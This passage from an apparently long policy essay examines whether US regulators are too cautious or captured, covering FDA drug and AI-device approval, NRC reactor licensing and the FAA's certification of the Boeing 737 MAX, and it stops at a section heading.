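William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, could answer Nelson's challenge. He listed the drugs introduced in Britain or the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind. He then reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the drugs important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, but those who knew of them generally wanted them. Wardell thought that Britain had suffered little extra harm from side effects and that the United States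 had "on balance, lost more than it has gained" from its caution.

FDA officials said at the 1973 hearings that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. The claim was nearly circular, because the agency was unlikely to consider a drug "known to be safe and effective" without the evidence it required for approval. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drug bureau, withdrew the claim and agreed that some of the missing drugs offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience.

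Two of the drugs in dispute were the beta-blockers practolol and oxprenolol. America already had the beta-blocker propranolol, but some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate it and might have done better on the newer ones. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Earlier access helped some British patients and injured others, so counting the drugs that reached America later than Britain is not enough to judge which country had the better policy.

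Part of the lag came from one official who had the power to block heart drugs. According to FDA staff whom Seidman interviewed, he distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972.

Congress gave officials little reason to approve drugs quickly. Commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that the agency could find no hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. This is good evidence for the blame theory, although congressional interest seems to have helped at least one drug, L-dopa, reach the market.

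When FDA managers who were trying to speed up reviews moved two heart specialists to other jobs, associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused the agency of serving the industry. Eleven agency scientists told Congress that their superiors always backed them when they recommended approval but harassed them when they questioned a drug. A government investigation reported in 1977 that managers had set out to "neutralize" reviewers who treated companies as adversaries, and had sometimes broken the law in doing so. It also found improper contacts with companies, but concluded that these had not caused the change and that the industry did not dominate the agency. The managers, appointed under President Nixon, had decided for themselves that approval should be easier, though an outsider looking only at the decisions could easily have mistaken this for capture.

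### How often a useless drug should pass

The usual standard lets 2.5% of useless drugs pass a trial by chance, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated a separate rate for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes, and used that score as the harm to a patient if the FDA rejects a drug that works. On the same scale, they scored the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every disease. They assumed a new drug has an even chance of working before the trial. They then searched for the trial size and pass mark that would do the least harm overall. A larger trial gives more reliable results, but it exposes more people to the drug if it is useless and delays approval if it works.

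Once the results are in, the rule given earlier gives the best decision, with *B* as the severity of the disease and *H* as 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, the highest acceptable chance that the drug is useless is 0.71/0.78, or 91%. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it is 42%. The last column of the table shows how often a useless drug would pass the best trial.

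| Disease | Severity | Highest acceptable chance that the drug is useless | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 72% | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 63% | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 42% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five, including diabetes, breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. The 2019 version, which Montazerhodjat and Lo published with Leah Isakov, gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

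These figures depend heavily on the assumed harm of 0.07, and cancer drugs often have worse side effects than drugs for milder diseases. They also assume a single trial. If the FDA demands two successful trials, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, so the agency would be far stricter than the comparison suggests. For cancer, however, it has often accepted a single trial or an early sign such as a shrinking tumour. The calculation is a stronger case against using one standard for every disease than against the FDA's actual record.

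### Activists, fees and deadlines

AIDS activists became a new source of complaints about slow drug approval. In October 1988, the month they protested at FDA headquarters, the agency issued rules to speed up the development and review of drugs for life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate measure, such as a blood count, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

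Drug companies wanted faster decisions too. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits itself to deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that in 1997 Congress cut the target for a standard review to 10 months and kept the target for priority drugs at six. Critics said the fees would make the agency too dependent on the industry. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

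No law forces the agency to meet the deadlines, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Officials once had little to fear from delay, but now a missed deadline is obvious at once and can put the agency's funding at risk, while a bad approval may take years to come to light.

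In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to value the earlier access at $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers and $7 billion to $11 billion for producers. They estimated that the total was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the law had caused every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted since it took effect, and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even then, the loss was about 56,000 years of life, so the estimated gains were between 2.5 and 5.5 times as large.

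The researchers inferred the gains from what people paid for drugs, not from patients' health, so the gains rest on the assumption that had troubled Nelson. The supposed upper limit on harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects. But withdrawn drugs must have helped some patients, and the FDA would have approved some of them even without deadlines, so the estimate of harm could be too low or too high.

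In the same year Carpenter, the physician Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan James Zucker asked whether the deadlines had led to hasty approvals. They compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs, checking which were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. FDA staff found errors in their data, and Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn or given the warning, compared with 5% of the 226 others. That is about 13 drugs, where the lower rate would have produced about four, so a few disputed warnings could noticeably change the comparison.

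Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suspected that deadlines left officials too little time for the last steps of a review, settling the label's warnings and planning how to manage the drug's risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and allowing for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems. Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer but also knew its own records well.

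Both 2008 studies could be right. Hiring more reviewers may have helped patients overall even if a few drugs each year were approved too hastily. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that the deadlines could have a net benefit. If the harm comes from the last few weeks of a review, the FDA could reduce it without returning to the delays of the 1980s by extending the deadline for difficult cases.

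### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although the agency's outside advisers had rejected the main evidence for it. Biogen had run two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. With more data, one trial then appeared to show that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

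The agency's clinical reviewers favoured the drug, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not relying on this as evidence of a benefit, but seven months later they granted accelerated approval on that basis. Three advisers resigned. Brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

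Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the approval process and in December 2022 called it "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of all its contacts. Agency staff also worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisers, who normally receive separate documents from the agency and the company.

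This record partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Biogen sought the decision and officials departed from their usual safeguards. But patients' groups also campaigned for approval, and the FDA had not approved a new kind of Alzheimer's drug since 2003. Carpenter's model predicts quick approval in this situation even if the company has no influence. Officials may also have worked so closely with Biogen's scientists that they came to share the company's view of the data.

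The approval was also less clearly wrong than the vote suggests. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and few patients ever took it. Biogen abandoned it in 2024 before completing the trial meant to confirm a benefit. Other drugs that clear amyloid have since slowed decline modestly in successful trials, so the agency's guess about amyloid may have been partly right. But the agency approved Aduhelm before it had that evidence. The table above doesn't justify that decision, because even a 5% false-positive rate for Alzheimer's gives no reason to ignore a failed trial.

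### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, the FDA loosened some standards and enforced others more strictly. In June 2025 it announced a national priority voucher that promises a company a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Companies can qualify by serving goals such as making medicines in the United States or lowering prices. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs when they agreed price cuts with the White House. A voucher does not guarantee approval, but if a company can earn a faster review by pleasing the administration, the scheme encourages the same kind of favouritism as selective enforcement.

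In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the division responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one main trial, supported by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval. The agency had also published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the proposal and notes that researchers already use earlier knowledge when deciding how large a trial should be. With these methods, strong earlier evidence could justify a smaller trial. Companies and officials could also start bargaining over the initial assumptions, because a company will want the most favourable ones it can defend.

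At the same time, makers of treatments for rare diseases complained that Prasad's division was too strict. He left in April 2026 amid controversy over the division's rejections of such treatments and its changes to vaccine trials, and Makary resigned in May. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, partly reversed Makary's policies. An agency that announces a standard in a journal article can drop it just as easily, which makes it hard for companies to plan multi-year trials.

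In July, Beasley reported in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* that the FDA had lost more than 3,000 employees under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and was trying to fill 2,200 posts. Its main drug-review division had had six leaders since January 2025, but the pace of approvals had not slowed so far. Some of the changes, such as shorter trials, were a response to competition from China, which now runs more clinical trials than the United States.

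Several former officials, including Pazdur, the former cancer chief, said that Makary or his department heads had made important decisions themselves. In *Former FDA Officials* (Vinluan, 2026), Pazdur says the agency is at a critical juncture. *Political interference threatens drug safety standards* (Blum and Rubin, 2026) makes a similar case. A spokeswoman for the health department rejected the charge and said it misrepresented the work of career scientists. Investors and drug companies often want faster approvals, but they have also asked for less political interference because they need to know what evidence the agency will accept before they pay for a trial.

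The leadership was still changing at the end of the year. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). It is too early to tell whether patients have been harmed, because safety problems with drugs approved in 2026 may not emerge for years.

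### AI medical devices

The FDA authorises many AI products, but it requires much less evidence for them than for drugs. Most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company often does not have to run a clinical trial. The earlier device may have gained clearance the same way, so a product can reach doctors through a chain of comparisons without anyone having tested whether it helps patients.

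By July 2025 the agency's public list included more than 1,250 authorised AI devices, most of which help doctors read medical images. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, looked for clinical evidence on 521 of them. It found no published clinical validation for 226, or 43%, and randomised trials for only 22. Some companies may have sent the FDA data they never published, so the share without any testing could be lower, but doctors cannot use unpublished data to judge a product.

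*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which the researchers thought might reflect investor pressure to launch quickly.

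Based on these figures, clearance appears to let some faulty products through, but that is not enough to conclude that it is too lenient overall. About 94% of the devices had no recall, and a recall may involve only a software fix. Larger companies also sell more units, so their faults are more likely to come to light. But a fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices it. If a program misses a tumour that the doctor also misses, the patient may never learn that the software could have caught it.

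The device rules also provide one way to handle software that changes after approval. Under a 2022 law, a company can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device itself, and it can then make those changes without applying again. In January 2026 the agency issued guidance that left more decision-support software and wearable health devices outside its review.

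## Reactor licensing at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed civilian reactors in the United States from the 1950s until Congress broke it up in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975. Critics accused the AEC of playing down dangers and the NRC of exaggerating them. Since 2024, Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to approve reactors faster. Under both agencies, companies have needed permission before building a reactor, so a reactor stays unbuilt if the regulator does nothing.

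### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the industry and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the government's hurry mainly to the Cold War, because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead. Electricity companies were more hesitant because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants and no private insurer would cover the worst accidents. In 1957 General Electric threatened to stop work on one plant unless the government helped, and Congress agreed to provide $500 million of cover on top of the $60 million available from insurers.

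In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to build a fast breeder reactor, a new type that produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners granted a construction permit that August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the advisers' report.

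In the commissioners' defence, the company had agreed to carry out further tests and would need a second licence before it could run the reactor. But by then it would have spent its money, which makes a refusal much harder. The reactor got its operating licence, and part of its core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Congress had already responded to the dispute in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every application.

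A more damaging dispute concerned emergency cooling. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that a melted core might break out of the containment building, so safety depended on flooding the core with water if a pipe burst. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break before reaching the core. A real core is 12 feet long and the surrounding pipes differ, so the tests did not show that the systems in real plants would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences and the AEC was seeking the president's support for breeder reactors. Public hearings on emergency cooling later ran for 135 days and revealed that the agency's experts disagreed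 with one another.

Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the NRC, which has some interest in looking better than its predecessor, but they also describe cases in which the AEC was strict. In 1971 it proposed cutting the radiation that plants could routinely release by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. Most plants were already releasing less than 3% of what the rules allowed. Two scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC had claimed that the existing limits could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the maximum allowed dose. Most radiation specialists rejected the claim, but it gave the public a concrete estimate of the harm.

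The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) leniency toward new reactors is a poor example of capture, because politicians and officials wanted reactors sooner than most of the companies did. Critics blamed the leniency on having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics made the same kind of argument after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. President Nixon wanted a separate regulator for another reason, to speed up licensing during the 1973–74 energy crisis. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

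### Few licences and high costs

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the problem and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Thousands of people left their homes. After that, NRC officials knew what a mistake would look like. As with drugs, the victims of refusing a license were less visible. They were electricity customers and people who breathed the smoke from coal plants that ran instead.

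The usual evidence of overcaution is how few reactors have been approved and built in recent decades. President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and that only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012.

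Preparing an application can cost more than the review. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million getting its first design ready for the NRC, though that included engineering it would have needed anyway. The technical review lasted from March 2017 to August 2020. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, at a standard rate of roughly $300 in recent years, and the 2025 order accuses it of prolonging reviews to collect more. That motive seems doubtful, because Congress sets the agency's budget and annual fees on existing plants largely cover whatever applicants do not pay. Still, each extra question a reviewer asks adds to the applicant's costs.

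The number of licences granted is also weak evidence of strictness unless we know how many companies wanted one. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Orders began to collapse before the NRC opened and years before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity use slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance.

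Researchers still dispute how much of the rise in costs was due to regulation. In his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that tighter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work because a requirement had changed. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

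These findings conflict less than they seem to, because stricter rules require more inspectors, paperwork and supervision, which count as soft costs. Delay also adds interest, whether the cause is a new rule or a bad contractor. A utility that has borrowed $2 billion at 12% owes another $240 million for each year its plant stands idle. At Vogtle, though, most of the problems came after the NRC issued the licence. The project cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and its second reactor did not start commercial operation until 2024. Regulation probably made American reactors substantially more expensive, but a quicker NRC would not have saved most of the cancelled orders.

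### As low as reasonably achievable

Critics of the NRC often single out its rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. The NRC sets maximum doses, such as 5 rem a year for a worker, and ALARA requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to go lower where they reasonably can. According to the American Institute of Physics, the rule is based on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe.

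Suppose 20 workers each receive 1 rem a year, well within the limit. Extra shielding that halved their doses would avert a combined 10 rem a year. On a common estimate of one fatal cancer for every 2,000 rem, that would prevent one death every 200 years. If the shielding costs $20,000 a year, it costs $4 million per life saved, which most American agencies would consider worthwhile. At $200,000 a year, it costs $40 million per life saved, which they would not. ALARA is a sensible rule if the regulator makes this comparison, but a regulator that asks only whether a plant could reduce exposure further will nearly always find that it could.

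The 2025 order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to rules against radiation below natural levels. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has criticised nuclear safety since the early 1970s, calls the model well established and internationally accepted. The dispute is hard to settle because measuring the effect of very small doses directly would take enormous studies. In any case, ALARA covers routine exposure, so it does not explain the cost of protecting against accidents, which is much of the cost of a reactor.

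### Davis-Besse

The same agency could be lenient toward a plant already running. In 2001 operators were finding cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of reactor vessels. The NRC's staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March 2002. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February.

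On 7 March workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid. Leaking coolant had eaten through the steel, leaving only the thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressurised water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. In a January 2003 reply, the NRC (2003) said that preparing the order had been prudent and that events had made the order unnecessary. The commissioners accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They particularly disputed that FirstEnergy's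 finances had driven the decision.

The staff were looking for cracks and did not know about the hole, so the delay was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. FirstEnergy knew more about the state of the lid than the NRC did. In 2006 it admitted that its employees had made false statements to the agency about past inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. Officials were in a very different position from someone reviewing a new reactor, whatever weight they gave to the company's costs. The plant would keep running unless they stopped it, which meant issuing an order, defending it against an owner who would lose money every day, and risking finding nothing wrong.

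### Deadlines from Congress and the president

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, with an 88–2 vote in the Senate. Under the act, regulation must not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society, and developers of advanced reactors pay lower hourly fees. The NRC now includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power" in its stated purpose. This restores part of the AEC's old role, although the NRC does not fund or develop reactors.

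The May 2025 order went further. It required the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. The agency may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault, and it can no longer charge fees above a fixed cap. A missed deadline therefore costs it money, much as it could for drug reviewers, but does not automatically approve the reactor. The order also called for staff cuts in some areas and directed the agency to reconsider ALARA and shrink its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum. The AEC had overridden that committee's doubts in 1956.

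The president also tightened his control over the commissioners. The law allows him to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without giving any such reason. The NRC (2026) told state radiation officials in a letter that another presidential order now requires White House review of its rules, and that this had changed how and when it consults outsiders. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) reports that Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the ADVANCE Act, has said political interference and understaffing at the NRC undermine safety. Her criticism suggests that some supporters of quicker licensing think the administration has gone further than Congress intended.

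The agency has become faster at licensing reactors. It approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after a 14-month review (NRC 2026). In November it issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant of four small gas-cooled reactors in Texas. The NRC counts this as its third permit for an advanced reactor in 2026.

| Project | Decision | Length of review | What the decision allows |
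|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Combined licence, 2012 | Almost 4 years | Building and, after final checks, operation |
| NuScale's first design | Technical approval, 2020 | About 3½ years | Use of the design in later applications |
| Clinch River | Construction permit, 2026 | 14 months | Building only |
| Long Mott | Construction permit, 2026 | 18 months on the NRC's schedule | Building only |

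The table exaggerates the improvement, because the two recent permits settle less than Vogtle's licence did. The developers still need operating licences, and the hardest safety questions may come then. The 18-month figure also excludes some preliminary work. Long Mott's developers applied in late March 2025, more than 19 months before they received the permit. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow, the chemical company behind the project, has not yet decided to build it. The head of the reactor's designer, X-energy, credited the NRC's staff and six years of reforms by Congress, which began well before the 2025 order.

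Other changes affect who gets to question an application. Contested hearings have often taken several years, and a rule completed in October aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months. The NRC will now start hearings while its technical review is still under way, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). That could save time without weakening any standard, but objectors will have to make their case before seeing the agency's full analysis. Another rule no longer requires the safety advisers to review every licence renewal. The investment newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) presents this as removing a bottleneck for 85 renewals.

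In July the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It would keep the linear no-threshold model on which ALARA rests, rather than adopt the president's view of the science. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity and leave the dose limits for workers and the public unchanged. But *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, from the American Nuclear Society, notes that the proposal would raise the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants release. Existing plants would not have to change anything, so exposure may hardly rise at first. The proposal would matter more for new designs, whose builders could save money by aiming for the limit instead of well below it.

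### Demand for electricity

The 2025 order lists artificial intelligence among the uses for nuclear power, and *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) links the president's plan to quadruple nuclear output to demand from data centres. Demand had influenced the regulator before. When the AEC was trying to keep its cooling tests quiet, American electricity use was doubling at least every ten years and some utilities faced shortages. For decades after the 1970s, demand grew slowly and few companies wanted reactors, so a cautious regulator caused politicians few problems. Now large electricity users also complain about delay.

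Data centres explain only part of the change. Congress was already reforming reactor licensing before the AI boom, partly because nuclear plants emit almost no carbon, and the proposed Long Mott plant would supply a chemical works rather than data centres. But the boom has brought a rich industry, and people who fear falling behind rival countries, to the side that wants faster approval.

Carpenter suggests using the statute as the benchmark for capture. By that standard, it would be hard to call quicker licensing capture, since Congress openly asked for it, but dropping ALARA and dismissing a commissioner are harder to justify. None of this yet shows whether the NRC has become lax. If the changes doubled the yearly chance of a serious accident at each reactor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, a country with 100 reactors would expect an accident every 50 years instead of every 100. Officials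 could learn almost nothing about which rate applied from a decade without one.

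## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must approve a new type of American aircraft before airlines can carry passengers on it, but the manufacturer's employees make many of the detailed safety findings on the agency's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. The FAA used it to approve Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators have blamed Boeing's influence over the FAA, Boeing's failure to share what it knew, and a shortage of government engineers.

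### Who decides what

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. Boeing employees can approve designs and finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

For a new design, Boeing proposes plans that list the rules each part of the aircraft must meet and explain how Boeing will show that it meets them. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers run the tests and write up the results. FAA staff then judge the results for the plans the agency kept, while Boeing employees called authorised representatives judge the rest. Before issuing the type certificate, the FAA is supposed to check the representatives' work where the risk is greatest. The FAA remains responsible for the safety of the design.

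The programme was meant to let the FAA delegate familiar, low-risk items and concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes much wider delegation. In 2013 the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%.

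About 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That is more than 60 of these Boeing employees for each FAA engineer. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing model, some of them new to the work.

The representatives are paid by Boeing and report to Boeing managers. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually. Under a programme it created in 2005 and put fully into effect in 2009, it authorises a whole unit within the company and has much less say over who joins. Boeing's internal procedures also made it harder for representatives to raise concerns directly with the FAA.

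Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate more. A 2012 law told the agency to work with industry on problems in its certification process, and it responded partly by expanding delegation. In October 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash, the president signed a law that went further. Once the FAA and a company had agreed on a manual of delegated functions, the FAA had to delegate all of them fully unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits. Boeing had lobbied for this requirement. It came too late to affect the MAX's approval, but it made delegation the default, so if FAA staff did nothing, the company's own finding would stand.

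### The flight-control software

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

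MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would force the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had raised it.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed readings of both strong acceleration and a high angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that the aircraft also handled poorly close to a stall at low speed. In March 2016 its managers approved a version that worked at low speed, no longer needed the acceleration reading and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the House committee he had not known that MCAS used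 a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing had a large financial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million with this customer alone. In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact", and an authorised representative agreed.

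In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. The rules did not require the representatives to report it. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off, and in 2016 Boeing colleagues dismissed a representative's similar concerns after a test flight.

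The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review and later delegated that review to Boeing. Hours after Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know MCAS had been strengthened. Some FAA flight-test staff did, but the agency's offices shared information poorly. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

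The FAA treated the MAX as an updated version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on the parts that had changed. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and too expensive to install a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first.

After the crashes, the FAA commissioned an outside review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the panel found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents submitted to the FAA. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that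 the panel also concluded Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately.

### Two crashes and an estimate of fifteen more

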